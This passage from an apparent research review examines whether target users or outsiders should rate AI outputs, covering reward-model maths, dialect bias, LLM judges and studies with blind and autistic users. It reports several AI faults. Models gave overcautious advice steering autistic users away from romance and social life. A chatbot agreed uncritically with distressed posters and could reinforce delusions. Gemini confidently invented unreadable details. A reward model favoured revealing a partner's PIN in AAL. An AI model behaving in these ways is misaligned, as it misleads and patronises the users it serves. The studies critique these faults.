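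The win rates are better evidence of a real difference. Switching from experts' to crowdworkers' labels changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points (standard deviation 1.9). Individual disagreement alone would typically change each rate by about one point if the models appeared about equally often.

### When does the order change?

Two neighbouring models swap places if changing the raters moves one relative to the other by more than the gap between them. Jha estimated that these relative movements have a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The closest two models in MultiPref were 0.8 points apart, so they had a 38% chance of swapping. When Jha repeatedly resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed place in 28% of the samples. The order was most likely to stay the same, as it did, but this was partly luck.

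For larger rankings, Jha calculated the effect of spreading more models evenly over the same range of win rates. With ten models, each neighbouring pair has just under a 20% chance of swapping, so there is about a 14% chance that none of the nine pairs swaps.

| Models ranked | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one changes place |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.86 |
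| 20 | 1.1 points | 0.9997 |

The calculation assumes that the change of raters affects each model independently and that the movements roughly follow a normal distribution. Jha had only six models to check these assumptions. Models in real rankings tend to be bunched together, which would raise the chance of a swap, but adding much stronger or weaker models would widen the range and lower that chance. A swap may also be trivial, since few developers will care which of two models one point apart ranks 14th out of 20.

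The mismatches in earlier sections are probably not independent. If outsiders undervalue detail, they will underrate every model that writes detailed descriptions, and the ranking could change much more than Jha's figures suggest.

### What a reward model learns from outsiders

The Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap between two answers' scores, r_A − r_B, into the probability that people choose A over B. Training works backwards from the recorded choices to the gap. If a share P of raters choose A, the gap that makes their choices most probable is:

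r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose 60% of outside raters prefer answer B, but 70% of target users prefer answer A. A reward model trained on the outsiders' choices learns a score gap (A minus B) of ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, whereas the users' choices would produce a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or +0.85. The model trained on the outsiders' choices therefore scores B higher, although most users prefer A. With 1,000 outsiders' choices, the estimated gap would usually fall between −0.53 and −0.28. More of their choices would narrow this range around −0.41 without correcting the error, which is systematic.

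Random error does less harm. If half the target users clicked at random, 60% of all choices would still favour A, and the gap would be +0.41. The reward model would underestimate the strength of the users' preference but get its direction right.

Many datasets could contain a mixture of users and outsiders. The table shows what the reward model would learn in the same example.

| Share of choices from target users | Choices for A | Learned gap (A minus B) |
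|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | −0.41 |
| 10% | 43% | −0.28 |
| One third | 50% | 0 |
| Half | 55% | +0.20 |
| All | 70% | +0.85 |

Users would have to supply more than a third of the choices before the model favoured their answer. Developers often can't check this share, or even compare groups of raters. Jha examined four preference datasets and could use only two. One of the others had only one rater per conversation, and the other contained combined scores that didn't show who gave each rating.

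*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) reports a related result for sequences of actions rather than text. Once one group's share of the data passes a threshold, a single reward model ranks outcomes entirely as that group does. The researchers confirmed the effect with data in which most users favoured one target and contributed ten times as much data as the others. The model still reflected preferences that everyone shared, such as safe behaviour over unsafe.

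Training a chatbot on the reward model can then make it give the answer preferred by a modest majority almost every time. In a standard version of this training, developers reward high scores but penalise the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour. If the chatbot was equally likely to give A or B at first, the ideal odds of A against B after training are e^((r_A − r_B)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and r_A − r_B is −0.41, the chatbot would give B about 98% of the time, although only 30% of users prefer it.

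These sums concern one pair of answers. A reward model is trained on many different pairs and learns which features people like, so reversals that follow no pattern partly cancel out here too. The damage comes from reversals that correlate with a feature of the text. For example, sighted readers liked chart descriptions that explained the data, while blind readers preferred statistics. A reward model trained on the sighted readers' choices could learn to favour descriptions that explain the data for new charts as well. Jha expects reward models to inherit differences between groups of raters, but didn't train one to test this.

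When raters don't prefer one kind of output over another, a reward model trained on their ratings learns to score the two equally. Sighted raters had no preference about the length of descriptions, so a reward model trained on their ratings scores short and long descriptions the same, and developers who use it have no reason to add detail.

### Models trained on different groups' ratings

Training on different people's ratings produces different models. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's replies on gender-related topics. They then trained separate models on equal amounts of feedback from pairs of social groups. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model to favour preferred answers without first building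 a reward model.

On average across seven base models, training on liberals' feedback led to emotional awareness scores 4.9 percentage points higher than training on conservatives' feedback. Scores were also 4.6 points higher with White raters' feedback than with Black raters', and toxicity scores were 3.5 points lower with women's feedback than with men's.

GPT-4o mini scored the trained models, so the results show that the groups' feedback had different effects, but not which model each group would have preferred. The groups were social groups, not users and outsiders, and people within each group disagreed a good deal.

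How the researchers combined ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Training on every rating cut toxicity by 24 points, compared with 16 when they used majority votes and 4 when they kept only unanimous ratings. The last method probably cut toxicity least because raters disagreed on 85% of the replies, so it discarded most of the data. Majority voting is especially risky when a few target users rate alongside many outsiders, who can outvote them on every item.

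Developers can also train on target users' own preferences. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Direct Preference Optimization*, Gao, Johnson and colleagues (2025) used DPO to adapt German text simplification to the preferences of people with intellectual disabilities. The clearest test of a mismatch would train one model on users' choices and another on outsiders', then have users compare the two without knowing which is which.

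### Do reward models mark down dialects?

Some reward models do worse with dialects that are rare in preference data. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They converted 1,843 prompts, along with a better and a worse reply to each, into AAL using rules that AAL speakers had checked. After the conversion, the models picked the better reply less often, by an average of four percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

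In one example, a user asks for their partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model preferred a refusal when the text was in mainstream English, but it preferred a reply that gave a PIN when the text was in African American Language.

All 17 models also scored mainstream English replies higher than AAL ones, even when the prompt was in AAL. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to answer AAL speakers in mainstream English. Some users may want that, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

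The conversion may have exaggerated the bias. AAL-speaking students had rated text converted with these methods as only moderately natural (3.01 out of 5), and reward models might give any odd-sounding text a lower score. On 2,365 pairs of texts with no automatic conversion, six reward models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored AAL higher and two showed no clear difference. But most of these texts were tweets without prompts, which reward models don't normally score.

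In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave ten reward models reasoning questions in standard English and in African American Language (AAL), each with the same correct answer. Eight of the ten gave significantly different scores depending on the dialect, but the effects were small and changed direction with the subject. Algorithm questions scored higher in standard English, while logic and planning questions scored higher in AAL.

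This is weak evidence against the earlier finding, because Yang changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same. Ranking depends only on the score differences between answers to the same question. A reward model that took half a point off every answer to an AAL question would still rank those answers correctly, but a penalty on AAL in the answers themselves would change the ranking.

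Neither study shows that the raters caused the bias. Mire and colleagues found little AAL in preference datasets and think this may partly explain the lower accuracy. But Yang found that even before preference training, language models were worse at predicting AAL text, so some of the bias may come from the text they first learned from.

### Which people do LLM judges agree with?

Researchers often justify an LLM judge by reporting how well it agrees with people, but the level of agreement depends on which people they ask. Jha had three open-weight models judge samples of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons. All three agreed more with the dataset's crowdworkers than with its experts.

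| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

These figures include only comparisons on which the judge gave the same verdict after the two answers swapped positions. With all comparisons included, the differences were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of them could be due to chance. Other choices mattered more. Swapping the answers' positions reversed between 24% and 45% of verdicts, depending on the judge. When Jha changed only one judge's required reply format, that judge gave the same verdict just 47% of the time.

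It is unclear why the judges lean towards crowdworkers. Jha suggests that their preference training may have tilted them towards crowdworkers' tastes, but had no information about that training to test the idea.

Other evidence suggests that raters' demographics make little difference to how well language models agree with them. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared three models' labels with people's on four tasks about toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. The models agreed slightly more with some groups than with others, but the favoured group changed from one dataset to the next. How much people disagreed about a text was by far the best predictor of whether a model would agree with any one of them.

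These were older models, and the groups differed in gender, race and education, differences that may matter little when someone decides whether a comment is rude. Expertise could matter much more in clinical work. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), which concerns dietetics and mental health, argues that an average user may miss errors or fail to see why a dietary restriction matters.

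### Who checked the judges in disability benchmarks?

In two benchmarks about disability, it is unclear whether disabled people checked the judge's scores. In one of them, *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) tested how 21 language models answer questions that mention a disability, using an LLM judge to score relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity. Three annotators scored 1,200 of the answers, and the judge's scores closely followed theirs, with a rank correlation of 0.84. The researchers report how well the annotators agreed, but not whether any of them was disabled.

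This matters more for some scores than others. A non-disabled annotator can easily see that a screen reader is the wrong suggestion for someone who is deaf but can see, but will find it harder to tell whether advice on travelling with a wheelchair leaves out something essential. The annotators also followed the same instructions as the judge, which may have raised their agreement with it.

*Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (Panda, Yadav and Malviya, 2026) examines how descriptions of people change when the prompt mentions a disability. A model might describe someone at a desk as working calmly, then call the same person withdrawn and tense when told they may have a mental health condition. An LLM judge compared each pair of descriptions and flagged speculation, stereotypes and pity.

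According to the abstract, annotators with lived experience of disability validated this judge. According to the appendix, one annotator had worked with accessibility technologies and the other was a sighted language-processing practitioner. The first may have been disabled, but having worked with accessibility technologies doesn't show that. The two annotators checked 120 descriptions, all about visual impairment, while the judge then assessed descriptions covering nine kinds of disability.

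Outsiders can do part of this job well, since anyone can see that "tense" appears in only one of the descriptions. Disabled people also helped shape the criteria. But whether a phrase is patronising depends partly on how it strikes the people it describes. In at least one case, the annotators saw a stereotype that the judge missed.

The researchers also used the judge's verdicts to train models with DPO to prefer the neutral version whenever the judge had flagged a description. The retrained models speculated much less and stopped producing the stereotypes and pitying language that the judge looked for. Since the same judge scored the results, the improvement shows that the models learned the judge's standard, which disabled people may or may not share.

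## Are the target users always the better judges?

Target users are not always the better judges. They can be worse than outsiders when they can't check an output's facts, and they may like an answer that doesn't help them. They also disagree with one another, so a few of them may not represent the rest. These are good reasons to limit what users' ratings are used to decide, but they don't make outsiders better judges of what users need.

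### Users may be unable to check the facts

A false answer about a picture can seem plausible to someone who can't see it. In *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024) had 20 blind and low vision (BLV) people and 20 sighted people judge answers to questions that BLV people had asked about their own photographs. The answers came from GPT-4V, an early version of Gemini and people experienced in describing images. Sighted people rated the answers with and without the photograph, and BLV people rated them with and without a short description of it.

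BLV raters found the answers from all three sources plausible, with an average score of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sighted raters who saw the photographs scored Gemini's answers significantly lower than the others for correctness and helpfulness, because some of the information was false. The size of the gap between the two groups can't be measured exactly, because plausibility and correctness are different things. Every group ranked Gemini's answers last overall, so a developer who relied on the BLV raters would still have avoided the least accurate source. But raters often explained their rankings by how much information an answer gave, so a model that wrote long, false answers might have ranked well.

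In interviews, BLV raters said that detail made them trust an answer and that expressions of uncertainty made them doubt it. Gemini rarely expressed uncertainty. One user asked for the expiry date on a non-dairy cheese, but the photograph was too blurry to show it. GPT-4V and the human describer both said they couldn't read the date, while Gemini gave one. Of the questions that sighted crowdworkers had marked as unanswerable, the human describers said they couldn't answer 57%, while Gemini said this for only 14%. A reward model trained on these plausibility ratings could learn to score a confident guess above an admission of uncertainty. Current models probably guess less often, but a blind user still can't check the photograph to tell when they do.

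Sighted raters were not good substitutes for blind and low-vision (BLV) raters, even when the photograph was hidden from them. BLV raters found incorrect answers more plausible than sighted raters did, and extra details less relevant. For example, when the question was about a shirt's colour, they didn't need GPT-4V's description of what surrounded the shirt. BLV raters' judgments are therefore weak evidence of an answer's accuracy but good evidence of its relevance.

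Users can detect more errors if they have several descriptions to compare. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) gave 15 blind and low-vision people descriptions of nine difficult images and asked them to point out unreliable claims. Participants received one AI description for some images and nine for others, three from each of three models. The nine were either listed or combined into a text and summary that showed where the models disagreed.

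| What participants received | Unreliable claims flagged per image | Correct flags, total | False alarms, total | Perceived reliability, 1–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 18 | 5 | 5.78 |
| Nine in a list | 2.24 | 69 | 17 | 4.76 |
| Nine combined | 2.62 | 91 | 13 | 3.93 |

The totals leave out opinions and irrelevant remarks. With the combined version, participants flagged far more claims and were right more often, since false alarms fell from 22% of these flags to 13%. Some of the increase must come from the material, because nine descriptions contain more errors than one. With a single description, participants had little information to judge by. More than half of their flags were complaints about missing detail, and one participant thought a chart description very reliable because it avoided words like "perhaps", although that description was among those with the most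 factual errors.

Comparing models' answers helps only when the models make different mistakes, and the study of ten LLM judges found that leading models often share errors. Differences between answers can also make people doubt a true claim. One participant distrusted a correct claim about Romania on a map because it appeared in only some of the models' answers.

Users also have evidence that a remote rater lacks. As one of Chen and colleagues' participants pointed out, someone holding a bottle can feel whether it is round or square. In *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues, 2024), 16 BLV people used a description app in daily life for two weeks. Their satisfaction and trust didn't consistently match the descriptions' accuracy, because they could sometimes work out what they needed from a poor or partly correct one. A sighted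 rater would probably mark such a description down even though it was useful. But users can also in this way explain away errors. Huh and colleagues cite earlier research in which BLV people often invented details to make sense of an odd description instead of suspecting a mistake.

Nor does sight guarantee a correct answer. The experienced describers answered 99 of the 230 questions that crowdworkers had marked as unanswerable.

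### Users may prefer what doesn't help them

When someone tells a chatbot that a friend hasn't replied to their messages because she despises them, the chatbot can comfort them and either agree or suggest that the friend may be busy. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied the difference between these two kinds of reply by having GPT-5.6 respond to 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice. It replied to each post three times, once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist.

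Two language models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the full set of nearly 9,000 replies. By their scores, both roles made GPT-5.6 more comforting, but it agreed with the poster's interpretation of events 13 percentage points more often as a friend than as a therapist.

In a much smaller set of 90 replies, 94 adults recruited through Prolific rated the friend's replies 2.87 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also missed many of the places where replies agreed with posters' views and moral judgements. Two clinically trained annotators both found such agreement in 30 instances, but a majority of the lay raters noticed it in only 18 of those.

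This is weaker evidence against users' ratings than the paper's title suggests. The lay raters were outsiders reading other people's posts. Someone in distress might be even less likely to notice uncritical agreement, or might know that the friend really does despise them. The trained annotators also had trouble rating agreement with the poster, where their kappa was only 0.40, compared with 0.80 for comfort.

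The similar helpfulness scores aren't surprising either. Even if agreeing with the poster's interpretation lowered a reply's helpfulness score by a whole point, a 13-percentage-point difference in how often replies agreed would change the average by only 0.13 points. Chi and colleagues had decided in advance to treat differences of up to half a point as equivalent.

More importantly, nobody measured how the replies affected anyone. Agreement may be right for someone who has been treated badly, but it can also do serious harm. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, analysed 3,984 social media posts by autistic users and found that ChatGPT helped them manage tasks and emotions but could also reinforce delusional thinking. A person whose delusions were being reinforced might well rate the chatbot highly.

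In *It's the only thing I can trust* (Jang, Moharana and colleagues, 2024), 11 autistic people took their own questions about communication at work to what they thought were two chatbots, and rated them. One was GPT-4, and the other was a graduate student who had asked a practitioner how best to support an autistic colleague. Nine of the 11 preferred GPT-4, which averaged 5.75 out of 7 for helpfulness, compared with 4.20 for the student.

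A counsellor and job coach who works with autistic students then read the conversations. She found much of GPT-4's advice similar to her own, but some of it worried her. GPT-4 advised one user to be approachable but didn't explain what that involves. Its advice also tended to rely on difficult conversations going well, so someone who followed it when asking a supervisor for accommodations would have no plan if the supervisor refused.

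Much of what participants liked was the presentation, especially the clear lists and quick answers. In Carnegie Mellon University's *People with Autism Turn to ChatGPT for Advice on Workplace Issues*, Andrew Begel, who led the research, says the chatbot's advice wasn't better than the student's. Participants' preference still makes sense given their alternatives. Five said they had nobody to rely on for this kind of help, and imperfect advice may be better than none. Participants never got to choose between GPT-4 and the counsellor.

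### Practitioners may have different aims

The counsellor's opinion isn't a measured outcome either, and she was only one person. Jang and colleagues argue that practitioners in her role tend to encourage clients to meet workplace expectations, sometimes at the expense of how the clients would naturally behave. Many autistic people reject that aim. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that hiding autistic traits can badly damage mental health. A practitioner might therefore rate advice poorly because it would make a worker stand out, even though the worker might like it for that reason.

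It's debatable whether the autistic worker should be the one to adapt. *NeuroBridge* (2025) presents a tool that instead uses language models to help non-autistic people understand autistic ways of communicating. Raters who compare two pieces of advice on fitting in can't suggest that alternative.

Specialists who set the aims without consulting the intended users can also build the wrong thing. Begel and other researchers examined 142 papers on robots for autistic people and found that 90% of the research left out autistic people's perspectives. Begel says one result was a lot of technology that autistic people didn't necessarily want.

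But this criticism doesn't fully apply to the counsellor in Jang and colleagues' study. She objected that GPT-4 assumed its users were comfortable with things like eye contact, which many autistic people find hard. She was partly questioning whether the advice would work, which researchers could test by following people who use it, though no test can show whether a worker ought to want to fit in.

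### Users disagree with each other

Wohn and colleagues' study shows how much members of one group can differ. They collected 345,000 replies from six language models to questions such as whether to go on a date friends had arranged. When the user mentioned being autistic, the models more often recommended avoiding social events, confrontation, new experiences and romance. Finding this pattern took an audit because a user can't detect it from a single reply.

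It was for autistic people to say whether the extra caution was welcome, and the 11 whom the researchers interviewed disagreed. Advice against pursuing a romantic partner made one participant furious, while another thought it made some sense. A third was glad of cautious advice because it might prevent burnout. Some participants valued caution in one situation and found it patronising in another. Several viewed the advice more favourably after reading the model's reasons. The six models are now old, and newer ones may be less cautious, but users would probably still disagree about how cautious a model should be.

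BLV people also differ in how they want information presented. When Chen and colleagues asked how the combined description should show support for each claim, five participants preferred the names of the models, four wanted percentages, four wanted no indication of support and two wanted phrases such as "well-supported". Caption users and learners of Japanese differed among themselves too. Hard-of-hearing viewers minded caption delay more than deaf viewers did, and the learners' first language affected which Japanese words they found hard.

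A small panel can miss the majority view. If 60% of users prefer answer A, there is a 25% chance that most of a random panel of 11 will prefer B. Recruitment can also bias the panel. In Huh and colleagues' study, 16 of the 20 BLV participants were totally blind, and 16 had been visually impaired from birth. None of Chen and colleagues' participants could see more than light, and all of them already used AI descriptions.

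Suppose that 70% of totally blind users prefer answer A but only 40% of users with some sight do, and that a quarter of all users are totally blind. Then 47.5% of all users prefer A. In a panel where 80% are totally blind, as in Huh and colleagues' study, 64% would be expected to prefer it. A larger panel recruited in the same way wouldn't correct this gap.

When users disagree, asking outsiders doesn't solve the problem, because their average judgment may not match the view of any group of users. The disagreement is a reason to recruit a wider range of users and report their views separately, and it may also be a reason to stop looking for a single best output. Seven of the 15 participants in Chen and colleagues' study were keen to switch between formats depending on the image, and several in Wohn and colleagues' study wanted to tell the system about their own traits instead of receiving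 advice for autistic people in general.

### Who should answer which question?

These cases support the rule that whoever has the evidence should judge whether an output is correct, liked or helpful, and that researchers should measure the result when nobody's opinion is good evidence.

| Question about an output | What should settle it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | People who can check it against the source | Whether a date is legible on a blurry label |
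| Is it relevant, clear and welcome? | Target users, including different kinds of user | Whether to describe what surrounds a shirt |
| Does it work? | A measured outcome | Whether workers who follow the advice get the accommodations they ask for |

Many outputs raise more than one of these questions. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), a diary study with blind and low-vision people, sorts the questions participants put to AI into types. The answer to "Is there orange juice?" is a fact that any sighted person can check. Other users wanted personal advice. If someone asks which of two shirts to wear to an interview, a sighted person can check that the AI has the colours right and has noticed the stain on one, but the user should judge whether the advice suits their taste.

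Like simplified text, emotional support can please people without helping them, so researchers could ask them a week later how they felt and whether they had made up with the friend. But users should have a large say in what counts as success. An employer might define success as fewer misunderstandings with colleagues, while an autistic worker might care more about getting through the day without having to pretend.

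## How can an evaluation be built around the target users?

Much of the work in such an evaluation comes before the rating starts. Researchers have to work out how many target users they need, find them and give them a rating tool they can use.

### Finding target users

When crowd platforms have too few target users, researchers can recruit through communities instead. For *Sightation Counts* (2025), a study of diagram descriptions for blind and low-vision (BLV) learners, Kang, Kim and colleagues wrote directly to schools for the blind. Organisations can reach people whom platforms miss, but each one tends to reach a particular kind of user. All eight BLV participants in the study were teachers with the most severe level of blindness, so nobody with low vision took part. Recruiting through several organisations, with a target number for each kind of user, takes longer but helps avoid such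 gaps.

Researchers also have to check that participants belong to the target population. *Focus Where It Counts* (2026) presents a system that picks out the most important objects in an image for people with low vision. The four people who checked its choices all had a formal diagnosis and could complete an online survey alone. A diagnosis is better evidence than self-report, but some people won't want to share one, and requiring participants to complete the survey alone would exclude anyone who needs help with it. A short call about which screen reader someone uses, and how they use it, is a simpler check that would catch many ineligible people.

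The rating tool can exclude the people it is meant for, as with the Mechanical Turk surveys that didn't work with screen readers. Having an AI agent build the tool may not solve this. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built 90 websites. Eighty got a perfect score for following the researchers' instructions, but none was fully accessible, and they averaged about 80 faulty elements each. Adding instructions about accessibility reduced the faults but didn't remove them all. An automatic checker can find an unlabelled button but not a form that is unbearable to fill in 80 times, so it is worth paying one or two target users to do the whole task before the study starts.

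Paying per item disadvantages people who need longer for each one, such as someone who has to listen to a description twice. Paying for time is fairer, but makes the cost harder to predict. Kang and colleagues paid their BLV educators about $80 to $160, depending on how much they completed. If $80 covered the standard set of 80 descriptions, the educators earned $1 per description. Sighted annotators earned about 20 cents, since they judged roughly 400 descriptions for $80.

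### How many people does it take?

Suppose BLV readers would rate a longer version of a description 0.4 points higher than a shorter one, on average, and that every participant rates both versions of several descriptions. The number of participants needed is about:

n = 7.85 × (τ² + ω²/m) / Δ²

Here Δ is the difference to detect (0.4) and m is the number of pairs each person rates. τ is the standard deviation between people in how strongly they prefer the longer version, and ω is the standard deviation of one person's answers from pair to pair. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If τ is 0.4 and ω is 0.92, the results are as follows.

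| Pairs each person rates | Participants needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 4 | 19 |
| 10 | 12 |
| 40 | 9 |

Extra pairs greatly reduce the number of people needed at first, but they can never bring it below eight because people's preferences differ. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed for groups this small, so researchers should add two or three people, and more to allow for dropouts. They should also estimate τ and ω from a pilot study, since the values here are only illustrative.

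Many of the studies of BLV people described earlier had between 7 and 20 participants. That can be enough to detect a difference of this size if each person judges many outputs. Small samples are a bigger problem with young children or readers who tire quickly, because each person may manage only one or two pairs.

Testing whether outsiders' preferences differ from users' takes even more people. To detect a gap of 0.4 points between the two groups, researchers would need about 24 users and 24 outsiders if each person judged ten pairs. Comparing subgroups of users, such as totally blind people and people with some sight, would also take about 24 people from each subgroup.

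### Testing what people can do

A comprehension test can show whether someone has understood a text, if researchers build it carefully:

1. **List what the reader needs to know, using the source.** Someone who writes questions from the AI's version will miss whatever it left out.
2. **Write the questions in simple language.** In Alonzo and colleagues' study of deaf and hard-of-hearing readers, harder wording hid the difference between easy and difficult articles.
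3. **Give the questions to some people who haven't read the text.** If they do well, the questions are testing general knowledge or are easy to guess.
4. **Try the questions on target users.** Replace most of those that nearly everyone gets right or wrong.
5. **Give each person one version of each text.** Someone who has read the original will find the simplified version's questions easier. Participants can still read a mixture of versions across different texts.

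Researchers must also decide how to score a question when the AI's version leaves out the answer. Counting the question as failed tests the whole output, while dropping it, as the study of readers with intellectual disabilities did, tests only how clearly the output presents the information it kept.

The fourth step matters because easy questions show little difference between versions. Under the Rasch model used in that study, a version that is easier by half a unit raises a reader's chance of a correct answer from 50% to 62%, but from 95% to only 97%. Detecting the first improvement would take about 250 independent answers per version, and detecting the second would take about 1,700. No single set of questions will suit both fluent and struggling readers. To compare the two groups, researchers can give each group some questions at its own level and some that both groups answer. They can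 then use the shared questions to place everyone on the same scale.

For other outputs, a practical task works better than questions. A blind participant might use a description to find the right tin on a shelf, or follow walking directions to a shop. Researchers should decide in advance what counts as success, including whether a participant who first picks up the wrong tin can still pass by correcting the mistake.

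Reading time is easy to record but can mislead, because people who skip parts of a text look like fast readers. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on testing medical devices with users, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), time is a meaningful measure of success only where speed matters clinically, as with a defibrillator. By the same reasoning, time matters for captions, because readers need to keep up with the speech, but usually not for a leaflet, which patients can read at their own pace.

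Task-based tests take a lot of work because someone has to write questions or set up a task for every text. The results also cover only the facts or actions the researchers chose. The tests are therefore much better suited to choosing between two or three systems than to collecting thousands of preferences for training.

### When to collect ratings as well

The FDA recommends interviewing participants after they do the tasks, but doesn't accept interviews as a substitute for watching participants do them. Someone may make several errors, notice none of them and have no complaints. More often, people make no serious errors but can point out something confusing that could have caused one.

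Both ratings and task performance are worth collecting when an output has to work and people can choose whether to use it. A patient who understands a leaflet but finds it patronising may throw the next one away. Ratings may be enough when the aim is enjoyment, as with a caption that describes a film's music. If a mistake could injure someone, good ratings shouldn't make up for failed tasks.

The order of the questions affects how readers rate the text. A comprehension question can show readers that they missed something, and they may then rate the text lower. Asking for the rating first avoids this, and an interview at the end can still explore why someone got a question wrong. The disadvantage is a longer session, which matters most for participants who tire easily.

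### Dividing the questions between groups

Some questions need abilities that the users lack, so researchers can give each group the questions it is best placed to answer. Kang and colleagues tried this with AI descriptions of school science diagrams:

1. GPT-4o mini and a large open model, Qwen2-VL 72B, each wrote two descriptions of every diagram. For one of these, the model also had a set of questions and answers about the diagram, which a model had written beforehand.
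2. Thirty sighted annotators assessed descriptions of 998 diagrams, usually three people to a diagram. They chose the better description in each model's pair, picked the best sentence in each description, and scored every description for accuracy, coverage, conciseness and variety of perspectives.
3. The researchers turned these judgements into about 16,000 preference pairs. They used them to tune two smaller versions of Qwen2-VL, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters (2B and 7B), by direct preference optimization (DPO).
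4. Eight BLV and nine sighted educators from schools for the blind assessed descriptions from tuned and untuned models. Sighted educators checked accuracy and coverage, and estimated how useful each description would be to BLV people. BLV educators worked from the text alone. They rated its usefulness as a summary, for multiple-choice questions and for essay questions. Both groups rated conciseness and variety.

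The table shows how the changes affected BLV educators' ratings, averaged over their five measures of quality. Effects are in standard deviations of the ratings, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Change tested | 2B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning alone | 0.49 | −0.17 |
| Tuning, when both versions had the questions and answers | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Tuning plus questions and answers, compared with neither | 0.36 | 0.58 |

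Tuning alone helped the small model but made the larger one slightly worse, especially on multiple-choice questions (−0.54) and essay questions (−0.74). The larger model improved when it was tuned and also had the questions and answers. Much of that gain came from conciseness (1.69), while the other four measures improved by only 0.30 on average.

The published paper's introduction reports a much larger average gain in usefulness for the 2B model, 1.67 standard deviations, but its tables don't support this. In the tables, the three usefulness ratings improved by an average of 0.50 with tuning alone and 0.32 with tuning plus the questions and answers.

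Even these smaller effects are uncertain. Each educator received 40 diagrams with two descriptions each, and the BLV group covered seven comparisons, so each comparison probably had only one BLV educator. Measuring the effect of tuning therefore means comparing one person's ratings of the untuned model with another person's ratings of the tuned one. For the 2B model without the questions and answers, the raw ratings were lower after tuning on all five measures, averaging about 2.6 compared with 3.3 before. Kang and colleagues warn that raw scores are comparable only within a pair of descriptions that the same people rated, but differences in how strictly educators rate could distort the effect sizes too.

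Two comparisons avoid this problem, because educators rated a tuned model alongside a larger untuned one. The tuned models in the table also had the questions and answers. The BLV educators' figures are averages of their three usefulness ratings.

| Models compared | Sighted educators' estimate of usefulness to BLV people | BLV educators' ratings of usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned 72B and tuned 7B | 3.35 and 2.98 | 3.78 and 4.43 |
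| Untuned 7B and tuned 2B | 4.65 and 4.28 | 4.20 and 4.35 |

Sighted educators favoured the untuned model in both comparisons, while BLV educators favoured the tuned one. An AI judge's choices matched those of the sighted educators. This is a reason for caution about relying on sighted specialists, even those who teach blind pupils for a living. However, each comparison probably involved only one educator from each group, so the difference could reflect individual taste.

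The study also could have divided the questions more cleanly between sighted annotators and BLV people. Sighted annotators chose the better description by whatever standard they liked, and both their choices and their scores were used for training. BLV people took part only after the tuning. A stricter design would use sighted people's judgements of accuracy to remove false descriptions, then train on BLV people's preferences among the rest. That would need many more BLV raters, or far fewer training examples.

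A task-based test was also possible, because the diagrams came from a dataset with its own multiple-choice questions, 9,708 of which make sense without further labelling on the diagram. Educators estimated how well a description would help someone answer such questions, but BLV pupils could have tried to answer them using the descriptions.

Sighted people can also provide a benchmark. *Accessible Text Descriptions for UpSet Plots* (McNutt, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) presents software that describes a complicated type of chart showing how sets overlap. In interviews, 11 BLV users found the descriptions informative. Sighted people could use the text in much the same way as the chart. BLV users can't make that comparison, but the result doesn't show that they would do as well with the text as the sighted participants, who may have had years of practice with charts.

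### What do other fields require?

Makers of medical devices face much more specific expectations than AI developers usually do. The FDA's guidance isn't legally binding, but it describes what the agency expects when reviewing a device. The most important condition is that test participants represent the intended users. The maker's own employees shouldn't take part, except in the rare case where only employees will use the device. The test should also include people with any disability that some users will have. For example, diabetes can damage eyesight, so a test of a diabetes device should include people with poor sight.

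The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if their tasks differ or their characteristics are likely to affect how they use the device. Children and adults are separate groups, as are professionals and lay people. A developer could use the same criteria to group caption viewers, since deaf viewers and hard-of-hearing viewers reacted differently to delay.

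Fifteen people are enough to find most common faults. A fault that affects one user in ten has a 79% chance of affecting at least one of 15 participants. The guidance cites an experiment in which groups of 15 found an average of 97% of the known problems in a piece of software, and never less than 90%. Groups of five averaged 86%, but one group found only 55%.

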